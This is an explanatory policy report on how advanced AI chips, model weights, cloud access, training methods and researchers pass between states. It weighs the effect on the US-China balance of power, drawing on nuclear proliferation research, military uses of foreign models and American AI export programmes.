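# The transfer of advanced AI between states and its effect on the balance of power

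## What can pass from one state to another, and who has it now?

Technology transfer is the passage of equipment, software, access or know-how from one state, or its firms, to another. States have long obtained technology from each other by purchase, gift, treaty and theft, and they now obtain artificial intelligence in the same ways. Advanced AI mostly means models, which are programs that a handful of large companies build by training. During training, a model processes enormous amounts of text, code and images, and billions of internal numbers, called weights, are adjusted until it can write software, answer science questions or break into computer networks. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model, and most of it comes from specialised chips. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

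Advanced AI systems may strengthen armies, intelligence services and economies. Transferring them can therefore shift the balance of power, the distribution of military and economic strength among states, in favour of the recipient. People who think the spread of a capability to more states or groups is dangerous usually call it proliferation, a term familiar from the debate over nuclear weapons.

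Governments that want to slow the spread rely mainly on export controls, which require a government licence to send a technology to certain countries or persons. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of some of the advanced chips that train and run AI, and tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment, according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025). Chip designers such as Nvidia, whose products supply most of the world's AI compute, then developed chips that fell just below the performance thresholds. In October 2023 the United States extended the rules to those chips and, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, to countries in the Middle East and overseas companies headquartered in China.

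### Chips, weights, access, methods and people

A chip is a physical object, so only one country can have it at a time, and having it does not give that country the ability to make another. The recipient can use it to train its own models or run anyone else's. The seller cannot easily get it back. Nvidia has built software that could show which country a chip is operating in, but Reuters notes that customers may choose whether to use it, and locating a chip does not retrieve it. The seller does keep control over the next generation, which matters because chips fall behind within a few years and a buyer who cannot make them must buy newer ones.

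The machines that make chips matter for longer than the chips themselves. A state with enough of them, and the engineers to run them, can produce chips without anyone's permission. The machines are extremely hard to copy, and they need spare parts and servicing, so the supplier keeps some leverage after the sale. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that favours tight controls, argues that withholding powerful chips from China helps the American lead most in the short term, while halting the growth of Chinese chipmaking helps it most in the long term. It attributes the present bottlenecks in Chinese production to American and allied controls on the tools. Those bottlenecks look severe, since *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, puts the output of Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, at less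 than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, measured in compute.

A model's weights are a file, so copying them costs almost nothing and the original owner still has them. Whoever holds the file and enough chips can run the model, adapt it and strip out its safeguards. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, points out that such a release is permanent, and that people can pass copies on and run them on private machines where nobody can monitor them. But the file does not show how the weights were produced, so a state that has only the file cannot build the model's successor from it.

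Access through a network does not transfer a model's weights. The user sends a request, and the developer's machines compute the answer and send it back. The developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model from a whole country, so access is the easiest kind of transfer to reverse. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that technology firms could use such control as leverage, cutting weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxation or content moderation. Even after losing access, a recipient can train its own model on the answers it has collected, a practice known as distillation.

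A foreign customer can also rent the chips themselves by the hour. Chinese companies have done so in Singapore and elsewhere, using American chips that never entered China. The owner can end the contract, as with other kinds of access, but a customer who has trained a model on rented chips keeps the weights.

Training methods are ideas that spread through publications, conversation and changes of job, and nobody can take them back. They let the recipient do more with the chips it has. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several tests because its developers had carefully selected and cleaned its training data. Few people would call the two models equal overall, but a control that counts only chips will miss gains of this kind.

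Skilled people carry unwritten knowledge of the method, including much about what failed. They can teach others, and they can go home. Their return is the closest thing to recalling this kind of transfer, but what they taught stays behind. Such people move in more than one direction. Segal observes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented.

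Transfers that are easier to reverse usually add less to what the recipient can do alone. An ally with access to a frontier model can use it only as long as the supplier agrees. Once the ally has the weights, chips and staff to run the model on its own, the supplier loses a means of influence over it.

### Sale, pressure and leakage

The same chip can cross a border for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what the owner's government may do next.

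A transfer is voluntary if the owner's government prefers it to withholding the technology and is not acting under threat. Until November 2026, the United States let companies in Singapore buy advanced AI chips for their data centres without a licence. A transfer is forced if the owner's government agrees to it because another state threatens to harm it if it refuses. In a hypothetical case, China threatens to cut off rare earth minerals unless Washington licenses a class of chips, and Washington gives way. China has the means to make such a threat because chipmaking tools contain rare earths. In *The chip war's next battleground*, the historian Chris Miller describes both governments as probing each other's supply chains for weaknesses of this sort.

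Leakage is transfer without the owner's consent, such as theft, smuggling or unauthorised copying. The evidence for it is usually indirect. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the difference as a sign of smuggled AI chips. Two countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, so the mismatch is evidence of smuggling but not proof.

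Real cases mix these modes. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, could lawfully buy chips under the licence-free arrangement, and American authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether it diverted some of them to China. If it did, a voluntary transfer to one country became leakage to another. Sales and bargains can also overlap. When Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could ship its H200 chip to approved customers in China, he presented the sale as an agreement with Xi Jinping.

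### Who has the compute

A chip may be in one country, belong to a company from a second and serve customers in a third. A country's share of world compute therefore depends on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user.

The best recent figures are for where AI chips are located. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so most of the world's supply has to cross a border and can be tracked through customs records. Epoch AI used such records and estimates of domestic production to calculate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including Chinese-made chips), and about 18% elsewhere. According to Epoch's yearly figures, as reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the American share rose from 60 to 63% between 2022 and 2024 to about 72% in 2025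 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received an estimated 18% of the chips by number, but they were much weaker on average.

An older survey by Epoch found that the United States had about three-quarters of the combined performance of large computing clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. The later study's figure of 10% does not show that China's share fell, because the survey counted known clusters and the later study counted chips. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data, cautioned that the Chinese figures covered only verified systems and were lower bounds.

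Ownership is even more concentrated, and most of the owners are companies rather than governments. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some governments have tried to secure their own compute through what Nvidia calls sovereign AI projects, which made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of these too.

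The American government can forbid a sale more easily than it can order one, so the American share should not be treated as something the government controls. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) split the supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which positions each country's firms held and which were located on its territory. Swiss firms held nine positions and Switzerland hosted production for one, while Vietnamese firms held one and Vietnam hosted four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither the nationality of the firms nor the location of production establishes government control by itself.

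Chinese firms also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these made up roughly a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026, and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. If a tenth of the world's compute is in China and a fifth of what Chinese firms use is elsewhere, they use 12 or 13% of the world's compute. This figure is rough because the two estimates rest on different models, but it still leaves the American lead very large. The rented share may also shrink, because a rule Washington issued in November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies.

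### Where the strongest models come from, and how far the others trail

Segal calls the AI world bipolar. According to his figures, the United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. The training of the largest models is even more concentrated in these two countries. Using Epoch's database as of August 2026, the writer Dror Poleg found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the estimated compute.

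The most capable models were American. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single score. In Epoch's table of late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 152. Kimi K2.6 was also the best open-weight model. "Open" and "Chinese" models are not the same, though this coincidence has encouraged people to speak as if they were. Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its models to itself, and OpenAI has published the weights of one of its own.

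Epoch's estimate of the lag, published on 29 May 2026, covers open-weight models from any country. For each day from January to late May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This standard was generous, because an open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings of the test results. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI eight months.

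The true gap is probably wider than four months. Epoch itself gives two reasons for this. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers could not prepare for, and leading American companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates the first effect and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It concedes that some of this difference may come from how the models are tested, because private testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may serve degraded versions.

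AISI's July 2026 estimate is narrower, covering only skill at cyberattack, and closer to what a defence ministry would want to know. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on simulated networks that a model had to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best American models of February, a lag of four months. On the main simulated network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

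The simulated networks had no defenders, so success there does not show that a model could penetrate a well-guarded system. The open models also had not matched the exceptional jump in cyber skill that AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026, and AISI declined to predict whether later open models would. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later put the cyber lag at six to seven months, as of 16 October 2026. Epoch used its own index and a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, so the difference from AISI's result does not show that the lag has grown.

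The estimates for Chinese models in general, open or closed, are less reliable. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary, cites an IFP estimate of an American lead of about six and a half months. It also cites a Stanford figure from March 2026 that put the best Chinese model only 2.7% behind on Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the answer they prefer. Arena gives some indication of which model people like to talk to, but it is a poor guide to which one could do months of research or disable a power grid.

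These lags all compare the best single model on each side and don't measure how many copies each side can run. With seven times the compute, the United States could run about seven times as many copies of a model of the same size. For a research programme or a cyber campaign that runs thousands of copies together, that difference could matter more than a lag of a few months.

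## What turns transferred technology into national capability?

A determined state can buy or build an aircraft carrier, but the hard part is launching and recovering aircraft from it while coordinating with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. China's navy had worked on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent in 2018, according to Horowitz (2018) in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*.

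Absorptive capacity is a recipient's ability to understand, use and improve technology it did not create. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal popularized the term in a 1990 study of companies, arguing that a firm acquires this ability largely by doing its own research. If states resemble firms in this respect, the countries that gain the most from receiving a technology are those that were already close to developing it themselves.

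### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, uses adoption-capacity theory to explain the spread of military innovations by how much money and organisational change they require. The financial requirement depends on the cost of each unit of hardware and whether commercial demand helps pay for its development. The organisational requirement depends on how far an armed force must change what it regards as its main task, and whose careers suffer when it does.

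Expensive technologies and those that require major reorganisation favour different states. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation, so they have traditionally widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Carrier warfare is expensive and also requires major reorganisation. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, recounts that most navies never tried it and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. When a technology requires major reorganisation, the leading power may even be at a disadvantage. Britain invented the carrier in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship and saw that a carrier could be a floating airfield.

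The organisational half of the theory is hard to test, because nobody has a good way to measure an organisation's flexibility before it succeeds or fails. Horowitz warns that arguments from organisational culture can become circular. When he applied the theory to terrorist groups, he used a group's age as the measure, and critics replied in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF that group size would be better. Researchers with this much choice of measures can fit the theory to many outcomes after the fact.

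Horowitz applied the theory to AI in 2018. He wrote that training an advanced system takes a great deal of hardware, but running it takes much less, and software spreads easily. If most countries could not get the hardware, they would obtain the technology only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. This describes frontier models today fairly well, but he was writing about narrow systems, such as programs that recognise objects in drone footage. Current models can work on one problem for hours, and users often run many copies at once, so the hardware needed to run them matters much more than it did then.

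Horowitz also expected armies to adopt some uses of AI much more easily than others. Project Maven, an American programme that used AI to search drone video, didn't threaten anyone's status or change the structure of the armed forces. Software that helps to direct a battle would require new specialists, new rules for promotion and perhaps fewer pilots. The American military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land on a carrier by itself, which Horowitz treats as a case of bureaucratic resistance. An army that receives a foreign model can therefore use it to process documents and images long before it changes how it fights.

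### Wide use against early invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks great powers rise more by widely adopting general-purpose technologies than by dominating new industries, which is the explanation many historians give. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, improve work in almost every industry. Adopting them widely depends on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the schools and professional bodies that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers.

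Ding's best case is the United States before the First World War. It became the leading economy even though Germany led in chemicals, which should have been decisive according to accounts based on new industries. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American manufacturing, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers. His counterexample is Japan in the later twentieth century, which took the lead in several branches of electronics but adopted computers across its economy more slowly than the United States did and never overtook it.

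On this view, a country may gain a lot from a slightly worse model if it has many people able to fit it into hospitals, factories and ministries, and will gain little from an excellent one if it has few. A lag of a few months behind the best model would also seem unimportant. But Ding is explaining economic growth over decades, with only a handful of transitions to examine. His evidence is of little use for predicting sudden military advantages, because a model that can disable an opponent's air defences does not have to spread through the economy first.

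### What a stolen design leaves out

In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that a rising power can't easily catch up by copying. Weapons have become so complex since the late nineteenth century that they are now harder to imitate, even though spies and global trade have made information easier to get. The Gillis compare Imperial Germany's effort to match British battleships with China's effort to match American stealth fighters. China should have had the easier task, given its foreign investment, trade and large-scale espionage.

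*Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), an interview, explains why it is hard to build modern weapons from stolen designs. A modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of components, and a tiny fault in one, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of slightly the wrong diameter, can destroy it. Stolen designs may be out of date, and they often omit the production steps. Even a perfect part may corrode because of the metal next to it. Mauro Gilli said that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

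Theft can still help a state that is close to mastering a technology. The Gillis noted in The Washington Post that engineers on the American F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost, so stealing the right detail at that stage might be a turning point.

Later events only partly support their argument. By 2021 China was flying its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese-made engines, which fits a long delay better than a permanent barrier. Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away, but within a few years cheap drones were among the main weapons of the war in Ukraine. The argument seems sound for machines at the limits of engineering but much weaker for simple ones that a state can buy in bulk and improve by trial and error.

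In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which people carry with them and cannot fully write down. They give the example of riding a bicycle in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the work. Soviet designers had a spy's detailed description of the American bomb but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, partly because they had to rebuild a war-damaged industry. Britain took even longer to make its copy, although several of its scientists had worked on the original, and war damage does not explain all of its delay.

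An American case shows the importance of tacit knowledge more clearly, because the United States did not lack industry. In 1952 it opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, whose designers had access to everything the first had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device, according to Michael Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013). The designers were also trying out new materials and techniques, so inexperience was not the only cause.

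Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a later experiment at Livermore that points the other way. The lab asked young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to produce a credible design for a bomb using only unclassified information. They succeeded in under three years. But they did not have to produce or machine plutonium, and much of the tacit knowledge lies in those steps.

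Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge usually does not stop a weapons programme, though it makes early failures more likely and adds cost and time. He also points out that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit. In the early years of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician who had the skill to do it. Now laboratories buy a machine that does it. A government that relies on other states' lack of know-how as a barrier should therefore expect it to weaken, and possibly disappear, as equipment replaces skill.

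### What nuclear assistance did

The best numerical evidence comes from the spread of nuclear weapons, because scholars know roughly who helped whom and which recipients went on to build a bomb. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, examined 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted assistance as sensitive if it was help with weapons design, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with a plant that could produce such material. He found twelve recipients, from China in 1958 to Libya and North Korea in 1997. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in the period, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance.

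Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that an event happens to a country in a given year if it has not happened there already. The model multiplies a baseline risk by a factor for each of the country's characteristics, such as wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. The coefficient for sensitive assistance was 2.093, and the factor is *e* raised to that power, about 8.1, so assistance was associated with a 711% increase in risk. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%.

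These figures are very uncertain. The first estimate had a standard error of 0.641, so the 95% range for the factor is roughly 2.3 to 28. Help from abroad mattered, but a domestic industrial base seems to have mattered more. The coefficient for industrial capacity was larger, at 3.430, which means that countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of similar countries without that capacity.

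Suppliers do not choose recipients at random. France and China helped countries that badly wanted nuclear weapons, and some of those might have obtained them anyway. To account for this, Kroenig matched recipients to similar countries that had received no help, and the estimated increase in risk rose to more than 1,200%. But matching removes only measured differences, and a government's determination to build a bomb is hard to measure. The cases are also few, a weakness noted in a Pacific Affairs review of Kroenig's later book, and his definition of sensitive assistance reduces their number further. Some of the coding is awkward too. Kroenig describes Egypt as a country that failed to find a supplier, but his table lists French help with plutonium reprocessing in 1980.

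Kroenig gives China's help much of the credit for Pakistan's bomb. Dennis thinks the bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons that China reportedly gave Pakistan in 1982 hardly sped it up, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. Both may be right, because Kroenig also notes that Chinese technicians stayed at Pakistan's enrichment plant until it was fully working. A supplier passes on far more by sending people than by sending drawings, but Kroenig's variable does not distinguish between these kinds of help.

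His definition leaves out research reactors, power stations and scientific exchanges. Matthew Fuhrmann studied these in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian programmes train scientists and supply equipment, so a weapons programme looks cheaper and more likely to succeed when a threat appears.

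In the same journal, *International Security*, Christoph Bluth and his co-authors, Kroenig among them, disputed in 2010 that the correlation showed causation. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor, so the wish for weapons may lead to the agreement rather than result from it. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), accepted that such programmes add to a state's technical capacity but found that their political effects work against proliferation. A state with foreign-supplied reactors attracts more scrutiny, so a secret weapons effort is easier to discover. The state also has more to lose from sanctions, because its suppliers can cut it off.

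Kroenig's result is the more secure of the two because enrichment plants and bomb designs are directly useful for making weapons. It is still unclear whether general civilian help makes recipients more or less likely to build weapons, and the answer probably depends on how much they continue to need the supplier.

### Weights without the method

Nuclear history is an uncertain guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, and it is digital and hard to detect. Of these differences, AI's digital form matters most to what a recipient can do.

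Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as the kind that people can put into words or symbols and so transfer "by impersonal means". Model weights fit the second half of this definition. A copy works exactly as well as the original even if the recipient doesn't understand why, which is not true of a jet engine or a bomb design. Running the model efficiently on thousands of chips still takes skilled engineers, but much of that skill is already built into free software, as with Dennis's DNA machine. Unlike a blueprint, the model can also answer questions about its own installation. The tacit-knowledge argument is therefore much weaker when applied to running a model.

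Building a successor to a transferred model still takes tacit knowledge, such as which data to discard and how to notice early that a training run is going wrong. A team that has only the model file can adapt it to new tasks, but must recreate most of the developer's work to build a clearly better model. The Soviet designers who had a description of the bomb were in the same position.

China's progress suggests that the barrier is lower for AI than it was for jet engines. Its companies have trained models that trail the best American ones by months, apparently without having those models' weights. They could draw on published methods, a large supply of researchers and, in some cases, the outputs of American models. Few other countries have come as close. A lack of absorptive capacity could explain this, but so could the scarcity of compute in those countries.

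### What cheaper training changes

Training methods improve every year, so a given result takes less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that each actor gets more from the compute it already has. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) made the same distinction for training data.

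Pilz, Heim and Brown illustrate this with three developers that have large, medium and small compute budgets. As efficiency improves, the largest is the first to reach a new capability, such as finding unknown flaws in software. The medium one reaches it later and the smallest later still, but by then the largest has more advanced capabilities. Whether the spread of a capability matters more than the leader's continued advantage depends on the capability. If any state that can design a certain pathogen is dangerous, the leader's further progress may offer little protection unless it has used its head start to prepare a defence.

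We can make a rough estimate of the delay by assuming that performance depends on compute multiplied by efficiency and that everyone has the same methods. If efficiency triples every year, close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for language models, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches any given level of performance about 2.1 years after the leader (log 10 ÷ log 3). If both sides also triple their compute every year, the delay falls to about one year.

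The second version gives a delay of nearly eleven months for a state with a seventh of the leader's compute, which is roughly China's position if one counts only the chips in each country. The measured lag of the best open-weight models is shorter, four to seven months. One likely reason is that no single training run uses a whole country's chips, so a follower can concentrate its resources on one model. Another is that followers learn from the leader's outputs.

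### A stolen model and a tenth of the chips

Suppose a state obtains the weights of a frontier model and has 100,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, while the model's owner has a million. Each uses half its chips to run the model and half to train new models.

The number of copies a chip can run depends on the size of the model. Developers rarely publish this, so this estimate assumes a model that uses 200 billion of its weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). Each weight takes about two operations, so each token takes about 400 billion. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it uses perhaps a tenth of that capacity when generating text. At that rate it produces about 250 tokens a second, enough for five copies that each write 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than people read.

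Training uses chips more efficiently, at perhaps 40% of their peak performance. We assume that training a current model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about what Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4 in 2025, and that training its successor takes ten times as many.

| | Owner | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Copies running at once, on half the chips | 2.5 million | 250,000 |
| Time to train a comparable model on the other half | 29 days | 290 days |
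| Time to train a successor with ten times the compute | 290 days | about 8 years |

The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of several, which would greatly change the number of copies but not the ratio between the columns.

A quarter of a million copies could search most of a rival's important software for flaws, translate intercepted messages or support every office in a government. For tasks that need only a fixed amount of work, the recipient is nearly as capable as the owner. A much poorer state could run some copies too. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of 25 H100s, though so few chips would run little more than a hundred copies.

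The recipient cannot match the owner at tasks where the result depends on the volume of work. If both search the same software, the owner can search ten times as much of it, or let each copy of the model think ten times as long. A shortage of chips also limits the recipient's AI research, because copies of the model can propose experiments faster than 100,000 chips can run them. Training a successor would take the recipient about four years, even if it used every chip and left none to run the model it had obtained. The owner releases a better model within months, so the transferred model loses value as an advantage over the owner, though not over states that have nothing similar.

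More efficient methods could shorten the eight years considerably, as the access effect implies, but the recipient would first have to discover those methods or obtain them separately.

### What armies have done with models they did not build

Public sources show much more about what AI armed forces study and buy than about what they can do with it. China is the most discussed case. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers, some from the Chinese army's main research institute, the Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They called the result ChatBIT and meant it for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. Their additional training used only about 100,000 military dialogues, which is very little by industry standards. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to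 enforce it.

By 2025 Chinese models had largely replaced American ones in such reports. An American official told Reuters in June that the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and related organisations, though Reuters did not verify the count. In October Reuters found a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. It also described a military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that used DeepSeek's model to drive itself. It reported a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take a military planning staff 48 hours. The researchers were describing their own system, and its speed does not show whether its assessments were good.

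The switch from foreign to domestic models matters more than the individual products. Chinese military researchers practised on foreign weights, then no longer needed them once domestic models were good enough. That is how absorptive capacity should work in a country with a strong research base. Stopping the release of American weights today would therefore take little away from China's armed forces, though it might take more from states without a domestic developer like DeepSeek.

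In April 2025 NATO announced that it had bought Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven made by the American company Palantir, for its military headquarters. The purchase took six months from the statement of need, which NATO described as one of the fastest in its history. The system combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff officers to identify targets and plan. Those headquarters already did this work, so Horowitz's theory predicts quick adoption. But most of NATO's members now rely on a foreign supplier for updates, and few of them could replace it soon.

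## Why do states share AI willingly, and on what terms?

NATO's purchase of Maven gave an American company revenue and made the alliance dependent on American updates. The US government had reason to welcome both, because foreign sales help pay for the next generation of chips and models, and a customer that runs its headquarters on a foreign system will hesitate before quarrelling with the supplier's government.

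Governments also share technology to stop a rival from becoming the supplier. Huawei and other Chinese companies have expanded quickly in Europe and Latin America, and Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* describes American export promotion as an attempt to keep foreign buyers from turning to those companies. Some governments and international bodies instead share AI to help poorer countries develop.

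Sharing AI to gain leverage over a recipient can conflict with sharing it to help the recipient develop. A government that wants leverage should rent out access and keep the model weights, but this leaves the recipient dependent on its supplier, and a government that wants the recipient to develop should help it manage without one.

### Resources, models or money

Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI or to its economic gains. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), identifies three motives behind proposals for it. The first is economic growth in poorer countries. In January 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in the lowest-income group. The second is technological self-determination, a country's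 ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical, as a leading state may share AI to win partners and markets, or to persuade other countries to enforce its export controls and accept common safety rules.

The report also distinguishes three things that a donor can share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and money.

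Development resources include compute, data, skilled people and training methods. Sharing them increases recipients' self-determination the most, because recipients can build their own models, but this also makes sharing them risky. A recipient could train a model to carry out cyberattacks or help design weapons. It could also compete at the frontier, which may increase the pressure to skip safety tests. Dennis and colleagues suggest that donors could lend cloud compute, which they can withdraw, and monitor it for signs that somebody is training a dangerous model. They also warn that one resource is of little use without the others, which is again the problem of absorptive capacity.

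A state that is given access to a finished model avoids the cost of training one. The main danger is misuse, since a model that helps a health ministry write software may also help a criminal break into it. Hosted access lets the developer limit misuse. Publishing the weights gives up that control but lets users adapt the model to their own languages and needs.

Money could come from taxes and foreign aid, or from the companies themselves. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. Money carries the smallest direct security risk because it does not transfer models or chips, although the recipient could spend it on either. The obstacle is political. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

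The safest thing to share therefore also does the least to make a country technologically independent. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, try to combine the redistribution of gains with technology transfer and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Technology transfer and non-proliferation will be hard to reconcile for general-purpose models, because the same weights contain both the useful skills and the dangerous ones.

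Governments had spent very little on sharing AI by the time the GovAI report appeared. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023. Washington has since approved chip sales worth thousands of times as much, mostly for commercial and geopolitical reasons.

### The American package

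Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025 to promote exports of complete packages of American AI. One of its aims, quoted in Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The Commerce Department launched the programme that October, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts. William Kimmitt, who heads the department's International Trade Administration, said he wanted the world's AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values".

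The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires companies to apply in groups that each cover five layers: computing hardware and cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health or defence. A buyer can choose to take only part of the package.

The rules shut out Chinese companies almost entirely. These companies cannot join a group or act as its subcontractors, and a package may not include their open-weight models, even though anyone can download them. Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. The department also looks for hardware with at least 51% American content by value, though it may accept less, which helps because a Taiwanese company fabricates most of the chips. In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply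 the main hardware or the models, but only for its own country. A package for France could then use French models, which might make it more acceptable to a government that worries about dependence.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports that companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June. On 16 November the department approved 33 groups. By then it had renamed the programme American SI Exports. SI stands for "super intelligence", which the administration now uses to mean AI in general. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The approved groups get faster export licence reviews and priority for federal finance, but the rules guarantee them neither a licence nor a loan.

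They do not guarantee a customer either. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* points out that selection is not an export contract, and that only 19 companies lead the 33 groups. Sixteen months after the order, the programme had therefore produced a list of sellers. A simpler route opened on 30 November for groups that form around a single foreign deal, which need not offer all five layers.

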